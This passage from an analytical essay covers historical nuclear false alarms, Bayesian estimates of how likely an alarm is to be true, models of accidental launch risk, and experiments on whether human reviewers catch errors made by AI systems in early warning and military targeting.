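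The best-known story about these alarms may have the wrong date. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, recalled being woken at 3 a.m. with news of 250 Soviet missiles, and then 2,200. He was about to call the President when he learned that other warning systems showed no attack. The Archive's 2012 account dates the call to November 1979, while Kimball, who updated his article after more documents were released, dates it to 3 June 1980. The hour fits June better, because Forden puts the start of the November alarm shortly before 9 a.m. But Kimball still attributes the alarm to simulated attack data, which caused the November one.

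Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had in no way brought the country close to nuclear war. Brown also believed that existing safeguards would prevent an irreversible step, though he told Carter the situation was "very serious". The political scientist Scott Sagan, whom the Archive cites, argues that the same errors could have had worse results during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. Podvig's reassurance about Soviet procedure does not apply to these cases because, in his account, the United States did plan for launch on warning, so its leaders might not have waited for an explosion to confirm an attack.

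### A research rocket from Norway, 1995

On 25 January 1995 scientists launched a Black Brant XII research rocket from Andøya in northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. It flew towards the North Pole and climbed to about 1,500 kilometres, bringing it into view of the Russian warning radar at Olenegorsk. The radar detected a real rocket, and by all indications the warning system raised an alarm.

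The rocket was much larger than any launched from the site before. According to Forden, its flight looked to the radar technicians like that of an American submarine-launched missile meant to blind Russian radars with a high-altitude nuclear explosion. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but Podvig thinks the notice most likely never reached the radar's operators. Norway later changed how it sends such notices.

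Accounts differ on how far the alert went. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, the terminal that connects the president to military leaders, to discuss the launch. Forden accepts this and writes that Russia was briefly "poised" for a full-scale nuclear attack. Podvig doubts that the briefcase was involved. No independent source with knowledge of the events confirmed that anyone activated the terminals that day, and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated the briefcase to Yeltsin the day after. Even if leaders held a conference call, standard procedure would have allowed them at most to issue the preliminary command, and there is no account of them doing so.

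Forden's evidence also suggests a smaller danger than his wording does. The rocket was flying away from Russia, and Russian satellites still covered the American missile fields around the clock, so he infers that Yeltsin's display must have shown no massive attack. Early news reports were also unreliable. The Interfax news agency reported that Russian defences had shot the rocket down, although Russia had no missile defences in the area, and withdrew the story about an hour later.

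### What is known about each alarm

| Alarm | Cause | Duration | What exposed the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1960 | Radar echoes from the moon taken for missiles | No figure | Not given in the Archive's account |
| January 1978 (Soviet) | Training data run on a live computer | Ended about 7 minutes before the supposed impact | A check by the early-warning army; details unknown |
| 9 November 1979 | Simulated attack on live screens | Under 6 or about 8 minutes | No detections by satellites or radars |
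| 3 June 1980 | Probably a faulty chip | 33 minutes | No sensor detections; screens that disagreed |
| 6 June 1980 | Probably the same chip | 17 minutes | No sensor detections |
| 26 September 1983 (Soviet) | Probably sunlight reflected by high clouds | No reliable figure | No launch visible in the sensor picture; too few missiles |
| 25 January 1995 (Russian) | Research rocket briefly taken for a possible attack | No reliable figure | Probably its path away from Russia and the lack of other launches |

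Forden estimates that the alarms of 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995 each probably lasted less than ten minutes. The declassified timeline for 3 June 1980 shows that he was wrong about at least one of them, so his estimate is weak evidence of how long the two alarms without a timeline lasted.

Podvig describes documentary evidence for the Soviet and Russian alarms as virtually nonexistent. Historians depend on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, one of which places Petrov's alarm in July 1983 instead of September. Podvig is still fairly confident that the most serious incidents are known. The American record also has gaps. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no records of false data caused by its computers and communications equipment, although its spokesmen thought such data appeared two or three times a year.

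## How likely an alarm is to be true, and what AI would change

All the nuclear alarms from 1960 to 1995 were false. Even good equipment would produce such a record, because nuclear attacks are so rare that a tiny error rate causes more false alarms than true ones. How much to trust an alarm therefore depends partly on the base rate, which is how common attacks are.

Bayes' rule combines the base rate with the evidence. In words, the chance that an alarm is true is the number of true alarms divided by the number of all alarms, true and false. In symbols, with A for an attack and D for a detection:

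P(A | D) = P(D | A) × P(A) ÷ [P(D | A) × P(A) + P(D | no A) × P(no A)]

P(A | D) is the chance of an attack given a detection, and P(A) is the base rate.

Suppose a satellite scans for missiles every 10 seconds, as the American Defense Support Program satellites did according to Forden and colleagues. The other numbers here are invented. One scan in ten million gives a false alarm, which comes to about 0.32 a year. The chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 each year, and the satellite detects 99 per cent of attacks. A second sensor also detects 99 per cent of attacks and falsely confirms one false alarm in 1,000. Over an imaginary 100,000 years, this gives:

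| Arrangement | True alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite alone | 99 | 31,500 | 0.3% |
| Confirmed by an independent second sensor | 98 | 32 | 76% |
| The same, but 5% of false alarms have a cause that fools both sensors | 98 | 1,600 | 6% |

Confirmation by a second sensor makes an alarm much more likely to be true, but most of that gain is lost if even a small share of false alarms have a cause that affects both sensors. Improving the second sensor would hardly help. Even if it never confirmed a false alarm except through a shared cause, the chance that a confirmed alarm was true would still be about 6 per cent. Reducing shared causes from 5 per cent of false alarms to 0.5 per cent would raise that chance to 34 per cent.

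How likely an alarm is to be true depends heavily on the yearly chance of attack, which nobody can measure. If that chance were 1 in 10,000, an alarm confirmed by an independent sensor would be true only 24 per cent of the time.

### When sensors are independent

Satellites detect heat from a rocket's exhaust, while radars detect echoes from the missile or warhead. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, writes that Soviet planners wanted radars as a second layer partly because they rely on different physics. Sunlit clouds that cause a false alarm on an infrared satellite should not produce a matching radar track. The planners also arranged for several satellites to watch the American missile fields at once, so that sunlight would seldom blind them all. But the satellites had the same design, so a software fault could affect all of them.

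Separate sensors provide little protection if their data pass through the same faulty computer. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 came from test data and a faulty chip, both downstream of the sensors. In 1980, according to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, Strategic Air Command received direct data only from the sensors that watched for submarine-launched missiles, and relied on NORAD's analysis for land-based ones. When its screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles, its officers had no direct data to compare with that number.

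Several signs from one object can also look like separate confirmations. According to Forden and colleagues, the Norwegian research rocket of 1995 resembled an American Trident submarine missile in three ways: its speed and height were similar, a spent stage trailed behind it at a similar distance, and it ejected its nosecone at a similar point. But all three signs came from the same rocket and the same kind of radar, and any large multistage research rocket might show more than one of them. They were therefore much weaker evidence than three independent sensors would have been.

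A second sensor is also useful when it detects nothing. In the invented example, this cuts the chance that the alarm is true to about a hundredth of its earlier value. If the sensor could watch only half of the possible launch areas, detecting nothing would only halve the chance. In 1995, Russian satellites could show that no land-based American missiles had taken off, but they could not rule out submarine launches. By 2000 many of these satellites had failed, and the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that the remaining ones could work for at most 17 hours a day. The rest of the time, the lack of a detection would not have made an alarm less likely to be true.

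### How a crisis changes the calculation

The more likely an attack already seems, the more believable an alarm is. Suppose leaders in a tense month put the chance of an attack that month at 1 per cent. An alarm from the satellite alone would have a 27 per cent chance of being true instead of 0.3 per cent, although the satellite is no more accurate. If the leaders reached 1 per cent by misreading an exercise as preparation for war, the 27 per cent is too high.

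The United States built this reasoning into its procedures. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Bruce Blair as saying that NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, radars and strategic intelligence about the likelihood of an attack, and that any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment. In a crisis, a mistaken belief that an attack was likely and one false alarm from satellites or radar could therefore have produced a high-confidence assessment.

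Blair also wrote that NORAD worried about saboteurs disabling its sensors. In a crisis, it was prepared to count an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack. Under Bayes' rule, such a failure is strong evidence of an attack only if it is much more likely during an attack than at other times, which is not the case if sensors often fail for ordinary reasons.

### The cost of waiting for radar

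A satellite can report a launch within minutes, but a ground radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon. For land-based American missiles flying towards Russia, Forden and colleagues put the gap at tens of minutes.

Reducing false alarms within one sensor can also delay detection. The Soviet satellites' shallow viewing angle and infrared filters blocked much of the reflected sunlight, but they hid missiles in the lower atmosphere. Depending on the wavelength, a missile became visible only at an altitude of 10 to 15 kilometres or 30 to 40 kilometres. The designers accepted a delay of roughly a minute in exchange for fewer false alarms.

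Decision time runs from when leaders receive enough evidence of an attack to the last moment they could order a coordinated launch. The estimates below come from *Appendix and Supplement to Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013), which took most of them from an earlier study. Each cell gives the middle estimate in minutes, with the pessimistic and optimistic values in brackets.

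| Country receiving the warning | Incoming missile | Acting on one kind of sensor | Waiting for both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Land-based | 20.25 (15–25.5) | 15.25 (8–22.5) |
| Russia | Land-based | 16 (9–23) | 11 (2–20) |
| United States | Submarine-launched | 3.25 (0–5.5) | 0 (0–2.5) |
| Russia | Submarine-launched | 0 (0–1) | 0 (0–1) |

Waiting for both kinds of sensor uses about five minutes of the available time for a land-based missile and, in the middle estimate, all of it for a submarine missile fired at the United States. Forden and colleagues calculated in 2000 that Trident missiles from the Atlantic could destroy Moscow less than 10 minutes after radar first detected them. Missiles from the Pacific could have arrived without any warning.

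Barrett and colleagues call acting on one kind of sensor "launch on warning" and acting on both "launch under attack". Both are launch on warning in the wider sense, because leaders launch before a warhead lands. The researchers assume that each country waits for both sensors in calm periods and may act on one in a crisis.

They also estimate how often officers would fail to identify a false alarm in time. If the time needed varies randomly around an average of y minutes, following what statisticians call an exponential distribution, the chance that an alarm is still unresolved after w minutes is

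P = e^(−w ÷ y)

Their most likely value for y is 3.5 minutes. About 1 per cent of false alarms would then remain unresolved with 16 minutes available, about 4 per cent with 11 minutes, and 40 per cent with 3.25 minutes. The formula is convenient, but the researchers say it needs checking against more data.

On these figures, waiting is still better when the threat is a land-based missile. The lost five minutes make an unresolved alarm four times as likely, but in the invented example an independent second sensor removes 999 in every 1,000 false alarms.

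### American, Russian and Chinese policy

The United States keeps the ability to launch during an attack. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, quoted in War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack*, the Biden administration wrote that the country "does not rely on a launch-under-attack policy to ensure a credible response". The administration expected enough weapons to survive a first strike. Presidents George W. Bush and Barack Obama had called for sharply reducing or ending the capability, but it remained.

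It is unclear whether the 2022 wording still describes American policy. The Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, told senators on 3 March 2026 that he planned no new formal posture review because the 2018 one was good enough, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*. By August, he was helping to lead a separate Nuclear Strategy Review, which the Arms Control Association (2026) says will guide changes to plans for using nuclear weapons. The reported changes concern tactical weapons and limited strikes, not launch on warning. Colby and the head of Strategic Command said public policy on when the country would use nuclear weapons would not change.

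Russia's 2020 and 2024 doctrines both allow it to use nuclear weapons if it has reliable data of a launch, but neither specifies how many sensors must agree. Podvig argued in 2025 that the reasons the Soviet Union preferred to wait for nuclear explosions still apply, so Russia's basic procedure has probably not changed.

The Soviet Union also designed its warning system to detect a large attack, not an isolated missile. Podvig concluded in 2002 that losing satellites and radars was therefore less dangerous than it seemed, since commanders had never relied on complete coverage. Ignoring apparent small attacks is a good defence against false alarms from sunlight and research rockets, which rarely look like hundreds of missiles. It protects less against computer faults, because simulated data can show an attack of any size.

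In written testimony to the US House of Representatives in April, Gebara (2026) described China as shifting towards launch on warning, also called "early-warning counterstrike". If this American description of a rival's policy is correct, a third country will depend on quickly telling true alarms from false ones.

### Estimates of accidental war

Barrett and colleagues estimated the yearly chance that the United States or Russia would launch missiles because of a false alarm. They used a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must occur together for a system to fail. Its main branch amounts to:

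yearly rate of mistaken launches = serious false alarms per year × chance that one reaches the leader × chance that the leader launches

A separate branch covers less serious alarms that officers cannot resolve during a crisis. The researchers ran the calculation 10,000 times with different values from these ranges:

| Input | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Alarms leading to a Missile Display Conference | 43 to 255 a year in each country |
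| Alarms leading to a Threat Assessment Conference | None or two a year in each country |
| Chance of a crisis like that over Cuba in 1962 | 0 to 6% a year, most likely 2% |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days |
| Chance that a leader facing a top-level false alarm launches in a calm period | Anything from 0 to 100%, averaging one in three |
| The same chance in a crisis | Anything from 0 to 100%, averaging one in two |

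The alarm counts are American figures for 1977 to 1983. They are much lower than the 1,500 to 2,000 conferences a year that the Russian Nuclear Forces Project cites for 1979 and 1980. One yearly count, 78, matches the number of possible attacks on North America that Hart and Goldwater reported for 1979. The lower counts therefore seem to leave out events that officers judged harmless to North America.

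The median result was a 0.9 per cent chance of mistaken launch each year, and 90 per cent of the results fell between 0.02 and 7 per cent. When the researchers assumed that leaders would never launch on a false alarm in a calm period, the median fell to 0.3 per cent. Nuclear terrorism that might look like an attack by the other country contributed far less to the risk than ordinary false alarms.

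A yearly risk of 0.9 per cent, if constant, gives a 36 per cent chance of at least one mistaken launch in 50 years. But the study's 90 per cent range puts that chance anywhere from 1 to 97 per cent, so it provides little basis for a precise forecast. No such launch occurred from 1975 to 2012, but this doesn't narrow the range much, because 37 years without one is strong evidence only against yearly risks above about 8 per cent.

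The least certain input is what a leader would do. If leaders have faced n top-level false alarms without launching, the researchers' method puts the average chance of a launch next time at

1 ÷ (n + 2)

They counted only one such case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, which gives an estimate of one in three. They found no case in a crisis, which gives one in two. These figures are high because there is little evidence, not because leaders were found likely to launch. The model uses the same approach elsewhere, so halving the number of false alarms does not halve the estimated risk. Fewer harmless alarms also provide less evidence that officers will stop the next one.

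The researchers also assumed that Russian procedures work much like American ones. If Podvig is right that Russian leaders would wait for nuclear explosions, roughly half the modelled risk disappears. The alarm data are more than 40 years old, and according to the study, NORAD has not released such counts since the mid-1980s. The researchers put more weight on ranges and trends than on any single figure.

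Barrett and colleagues compare their result with Martin Hellman's estimate that nuclear deterrence between the two countries has about a 1 per cent chance of failing each year. The agreement only weakly supports their result, because Hellman's figure covers every route to war while theirs covers only mistaken launches, and because they took their estimate of how often crises occur from his work.

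The model is more useful for comparing ways to reduce the risk. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, and each believed the other was doing so, the median yearly risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent. The number of false alarms would stay the same, but officers would have more time to recognise them. If both countries lowered their alert levels half the time, the risk would fall by about half.

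### Government plans for AI in warning

The clearest American plan is the 2026 call by the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit for software that would combine sensor data and issue alerts. Less is public about Russian and Chinese plans.

Most official commitments cover the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the alarm that leads to it. A US law for fiscal 2025 protects the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision must require human action, and the Trump administration reaffirmed it in May 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Engaging the Younger Generations*. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A government could keep both commitments while using AI to decide which detections become alarms.

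### What AI could improve

Better software could reject more harmless signals. Harmless events and sensor changes caused most of the American conference calls in 1979, so a reliable filter could free up a lot of officers' attention. If AI removed nine in ten of the first sensor's false alarms in the invented example, an alarm confirmed by an independent second sensor would be true 97 per cent of the time, up from 76 per cent.

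This benefit depends on which false alarms the software removes. If it rejected nine in ten ordinary false alarms but none of those that trigger both sensors, a confirmed alarm would still be true only about 6 per cent of the time. Some improvements need no AI. A conventional program can guard against another alarm like that of 1983 by calculating when the sun, the clouds and the satellite will line up and warning officers in advance.

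Faster data processing, such as the five-second results that the Defense Innovation Unit wants, could reduce only the smaller part of the delay in getting radar confirmation, because most of it comes from the missile's flight. AI that recognised missiles against sunlit clouds could recover part of the first minute that the Soviet design gave up, but only if the sensor received enough light from the missiles.

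AI could save more time by helping officers explain an alarm. Suppose it halved the average time they need from 3.5 to 1.75 minutes. Under Barrett and colleagues' formula, the share of false alarms still unresolved after 11 minutes would fall from 4 to 0.2 per cent. The share unresolved after 3.25 minutes would fall from 40 to 16 per cent. If leaders had no time, as in the middle estimate for a submarine attack on Russia, faster analysis would make no difference.

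### What AI could make worse

Developers have many recordings of test launches but none of a large nuclear attack, so they would have to train warning software partly on simulations. That could make the software vulnerable to false alarms like the one in November 1979, which a simulated attack caused. Software trained on similar simulations might have identified that attack as real with high confidence.

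Very low false-alarm rates are also hard to prove. If a system gives no false alarm in n independent scans, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate is below about 3 ÷ n. Showing that the rate is below one in ten million therefore takes 30 million scans, or nine and a half years of data from one satellite. Developers could replay old recordings, but these may not show how the software would respond to a new sensor or an unfamiliar kind of cloud. Image-recognition software can also classify an image differently when it shifts by one pixel, so a correct result on one scene does not guarantee a correct result on a nearly identical one.

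AI could also make separate sensors less independent. If developers trained the satellite and radar software on the same simulated attacks, a mistake in the simulation could affect both. If a program merges the satellite and radar data into one score, an officer who sees only that score may not know whether the two sensors agreed or one very strong signal outweighed the other. Showing each sensor's result separately would preserve that information.

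A confidence score can mislead even if it was accurate in testing. Suppose developers test a model on satellite alarms, half of them real attacks and half false, and 99 per cent of the alarms that score 0.99 are real. In the invented example, only 0.3 per cent of the satellite's alarms are real. If the model's evidence is just as good in service, an alarm that scores 0.99 has a 24 per cent chance of being true:

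odds of attack = 0.0031 × (0.99 ÷ 0.01) = 0.31, and 0.31 ÷ 1.31 = 24%

Developers can correct for this if they know the true base rate, but for nuclear attack nobody does.

### June 1980 with an AI-generated screen

In a 2023 post for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, Podvig uses the alarms of June 1980 to consider what AI might change. Officers had satellite and radar data that showed no attack, yet they gave considerable weight to a screen displaying random numbers. Podvig asks what would have happened if sophisticated AI had produced an assessment instead. A call to NORAD might not have settled the matter if NORAD's staff did not know how the software had reached its conclusion.

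AI trained to produce coherent assessments might also have turned the implausible numbers of 1980 into a more convincing picture. Podvig offers this as a thought experiment and says he had not reviewed the research on AI in nuclear decisions.

Podvig thinks the design of the command network and the assumptions behind it matter more than whether the technology is old or new, and he doesn't conclude that AI is the main danger. For example, the constant test messages that the faulty chip corrupted had created a new way for the system to fail. Officers trained to expect a Soviet attack at any moment then followed procedures built on the same expectation. Podvig suggests that it might have helped if their checklists had let them say that they did not trust the system and could not explain its behaviour.

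Whether AI would have caught the error depends on where it was installed. At NORAD, it would have analysed correct sensor data before the chip corrupted the message. At Strategic Air Command, software that received only NORAD's messages would have analysed the false numbers. Software with direct access to all the satellites and radars could have detected the contradiction, but so could a simple rule comparing the number of missiles on the screen with the number the sensors had detected.

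## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's errors

People rejected every known nuclear false alarm before anyone launched a missile. At Minab, however, analysts, lawyers and commanders approved a target that had been a school for years. The presence of human reviewers therefore doesn't explain why they caught the false alarms but not the targeting error.

Experiments can test the claim behind human review, which is that a reviewer should catch an error if they have information or context the machine lacks, or doubts about its output, and enough time to use them. A reviewer who has only the machine's output and a few seconds meets none of these conditions.

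### What the successful reviewers had

The cases in earlier sections suggest four things that help:

| What helps | Where reviewers had it | Where reviewers lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from another source | In 1980, satellites and radars showed no missiles | In 1999, American databases still gave the Chinese embassy's old address |
| Knowledge of the system's faults | Petrov knew that the new satellite system was unreliable | In 2003, Patriot crews had not learned that the system could misclassify aircraft |
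| A reason to find the report implausible | Five missiles were too few for a surprise attack | The Patriot crew was expecting missiles |
| Time and authority to wait | In 1980, duty officers could discuss the data in a conference call | The Patriot crew had about a minute |

To catch a system's errors, reviewers need to know how it classifies objects and what its sensors can't detect, as well as its error rate. Just Security's *The Machine Got it Wrong?* gives the example of a rule that marks any object approaching at more than 300 knots as a threat. Airliners often fly faster than that, sometimes towards military sites, so the marking means little in airspace that civilians also use. An operator who doesn't know the rule can't allow for this. Similarly, infrared images contain no colour, so a reviewer can't rule out that a building is a hospital just because no red cross is visible on its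 roof.

The record of nuclear alarms is weaker evidence for human judgement than it looks. Every alarm was false, so an officer who dismissed them all without looking would also have been right every time. Nobody knows whether the same officers would have recognised a real attack.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias leads people to make errors of commission, when they follow a system's wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they fail to act because the system gave no alert. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

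*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. They then usually received advice, attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

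Participants changed 23 per cent of their answers after receiving advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI. It peaked at 25 per cent for people with a moderate amount and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do.

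Some of the advice was right, so a changed answer is not necessarily a mistake. On average, participants had identified only 53 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Many of them therefore had little skill of their own to rely on.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. It compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, a careful look at the aircraft was enough to find the right answer. When the AI advice was wrong in these rounds, 8.3 per cent of the cadets' answers followed it, compared with 18.2 per cent of the comparison group's. These figures are adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

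The difference may come from West Point's training or from the kind of student it admits. The cadets also took the test in 2025, three years after the public. They identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52 per cent for the public, and statistical adjustment cannot fully correct for a gap that large.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-judged trust. But in the experiment, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A developer's unjustified claim of thorough testing might sway officers in the same way.

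The study probably overstates how often people rejected correct AI advice, which it puts at about 45 per cent of trials in both groups. A rate that high would be a serious problem, but the count seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer, leaving nothing to change. For the public, the count is 1,592 trials, roughly the total expected if 702 people each completed five easy rounds and received AI advice in 45 per cent of them.

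People relied on a machine far more when they couldn't check the evidence. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had 135 people carry out a simulated drone mission. In each trial, participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, half with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with the answer at random, and the participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

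When the robot disagreed, participants reversed 58.3 per cent of their identifications, and accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent. They didn't follow the robot blindly. If they had reversed right and wrong answers equally often, accuracy would have fallen further:

0.721 × 0.417 + 0.279 × 0.583 = 46%

When the robot agreed with participants, those who kept their answer became 16 per cent more confident on average, even though the agreement was random. Holbrook and colleagues designed the task to create uncertainty, not to copy a real targeting procedure.

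*Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2025) used a task closer to a drone operator's work. Seventeen people in virtual-reality headsets watched the view from a drone over countryside. As each object came into view, a red marker (target) or a blue one (not a target) appeared over it, and participants had 2.5 seconds to give their own answer. The researchers had told them that the AI choosing the colours was imperfect. In low light, when the colour was wrong, participants were right on average only 43.5 per cent of the time, worse than guessing.

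Unlike participants in the aircraft studies, those in this test saw the machine's answer before forming their own. Brain recordings suggest that people who followed a wrong colour had still registered the object correctly by sight. If that holds in larger studies, the error lies in how people weigh the machine's answer against what they see.

Experts also miss the machine's errors, though they do better than non-experts. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with AI advice. The advice improved their estimates overall, but about 7 per cent of the time they gave up a correct judgement to follow wrong advice.

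The experts worked under time pressure on half of the images. The pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI.

These studies count errors differently, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Still, the large differences fit the claim that reviewers need evidence of their own. The pathologists and the cadets in the easier rounds could study an image that contained the answer. Holbrook's participants had only a memory of a brief flash, and Baker's had a few seconds in poor light. An officer with a sharp image and ten minutes is in a position like the pathologists', unlike one who spends 20 seconds on each name, as an Israeli officer reportedly did with Lavender's list.

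People may also trust a machine to identify an object but not to decide what is right. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical military decisions, participants often wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals, and none mentioned following the robot blindly. These comments show their attitudes but may not predict their behavior, since Holbrook's participants might have written the same before reversing most of their answers.

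### Why rare errors are the hardest to catch

A reviewer can correct a machine's mistakes but can also overturn its correct answers. If the machine is wrong in a share e of cases, the reviewer catches a share c of those errors, and the reviewer wrongly overturns a share w of the correct answers, then

final error rate = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w

As the machine improves, e shrinks and there are fewer errors to catch, but more correct answers for the reviewer to spoil.

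The drone test gives rough values for c and w. Its averages imply that about 17 per cent of the colours were wrong. The average person gave the right answer for 43.5 per cent of these and about 93 per cent of the rest, so c is 0.435 and w is about 0.07. Baker and colleagues also simulated majority votes by combining the answers of eight people who had worked separately. The majority was right 42.6 per cent of the time when the colour was wrong and 99.0 per cent when it was right. The table shows the final error rate if c and w stayed the same while the AI improved:

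| Errors by the AI alone | One person with the AI | Majority of eight with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 15.5% | 10.6% |
| 5% | 9.6% | 3.8% |
| 1% | 7.6% | 1.6% |

A single reviewer slightly improves on the weakest AI but makes the two better ones worse. The vote helps more because it removes most individual slips, such as late answers. It does not catch more of the AI's errors, because the same wrong colour misled everyone. These figures come from 17 volunteers under severe time pressure, so trained analysts with more time should do better.

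In practice, c would probably fall as errors became rarer. People tend to miss more of what they are looking for when it seldom appears, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells among images of white blood cells. When one image in ten showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51.1 per cent of the cancerous cells, even though the researchers had told them the proportion.

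Majority votes by seven reviewers missed even more errors. If seven people err independently and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right 71 per cent of the time, but this falls to 29 per cent if each has only a 40 per cent chance. Adding reviewers to a majority vote therefore helps only if each one is more likely than not to catch the error.

A reviewer looking for one wrong target among a hundred correct ones has a task similar to these students', although they were not checking a machine's work. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* describes how a fighter pilot supervising armed drones might receive a list of targets in the middle of combat and, in the rush, overlook a civilian aircraft wrongly marked as a threat. This scenario is part of an argument rather than an experiment, but it fits the laboratory results.

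Practice can reduce the effect. In a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, Epping and colleagues kept the share of cancerous cells in the real work at 20 per cent and varied only the share among images that came with feedback. When half of the feedback images showed cancerous cells, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the real work as well.

Counting errors treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which they seldom are. Suppose approving a wrong target is K times as bad as refusing a right one. Review then does more good than harm if

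K × e × c > (1 − e) × w

If the AI is wrong 1 per cent of the time, a reviewer who performs like one person in the drone test is worth keeping only if K is more than about 16. Someone who thinks killing a family by mistake is a hundred times worse than letting a rocket launcher escape would keep even this weak reviewer.

### Whether a confidence score helps the reviewer

A confidence score can help a reviewer decide where to spend limited time. Suppose an analyst has an hour to review 100 proposed targets, five of them wrong. Dividing the hour evenly gives each target 36 seconds. If the wrong ones are all among the 20 with the lowest scores, the analyst can spend three minutes on each of those 20 and catch more errors. But if the wrong targets have high scores, this method leaves them unreviewed. The overconfident Air Force recogniser would have misled an analyst in this way.

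Experiments have found both benefits and limits to showing people how confident an AI is. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that people who saw the AI's confidence relied less on its wrong suggestions. In a study of breast-cancer diagnosis, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), low confidence scores made users trust and agree with the AI less and take longer to diagnose. The extra time is useful if it goes to doubtful cases, but a Patriot crew might not have it. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes earlier research in which confidence scores helped people judge how far to trust a model but did not, by themselves, improve the decisions people made with it.

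People can learn to correct for a misleading score. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants got better over many trials at predicting from an AI's score whether its answer was right, even when a high score meant that the answer was more likely to be wrong. But this kind of learning depends on finding out whether the AI was right. An analyst may never learn whether the people in a bombed building were fighters, and an officer at a warning centre may never see a real attack.

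Explanations of the machine's answer can also make people overconfident. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants saw an AI's answer and then an explanation of it. The explanation raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 but did not make them more accurate. They were right 49.8 per cent of the time after seeing the AI's answer. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76 per cent of the time, so they would probably have done better by copying it.

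### When people make the error

In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, mistakenly overruled it. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier report that Kahn co-wrote, not the Navy's inquiry, and do not describe what the crew saw on their screens.

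If this account is right, the Vincennes crew made the opposite mistake to the Patriot crew of 2003, who accepted a false missile symbol and shot down a Tornado. Training crews to doubt their displays might have saved the Tornado but would have made the Vincennes error more likely. Crews need a way to tell when the system is wrong, and general advice to trust it more, or to trust it less, doesn't give them one.

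People also misread images when no recognition software is involved. On 16 July 2014, Israeli forces in Gaza attacked figures whom drone operators had identified as Hamas operatives. The figures were children, and the attack killed four of them and injured four others. An Israeli military investigation attributed the mistake to a misreading of the drone video.

On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul hit a white Toyota Corolla that US forces believed was carrying a bomb for an attack on the airport. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. A US military investigation found that people had misinterpreted the intelligence, which included eight hours of drone video.

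The Kabul analysts had far more time than anyone in the laboratory tests. But extra hours of video may not help a person who already believes that the driver is a terrorist, because confirmation bias can make ordinary actions look suspicious.

Human errors are also common in the wider record of civilian deaths. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) cites an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents in which military operations harmed civilians. Commanders had knowingly accepted the harm in some, but in the vast majority people had either missed signs that civilians were present or mistaken civilians for fighters. These errors occurred even in militaries that carried out a legal and policy review of every strike.

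This is strong evidence that human review often fails, but it doesn't show that software would do better. People made nearly all the decisions in those operations, so they were bound to make nearly all the mistakes. The analysis also leaves out strikes that a reviewer stopped, because those strikes harmed nobody.

### What each position would need to show

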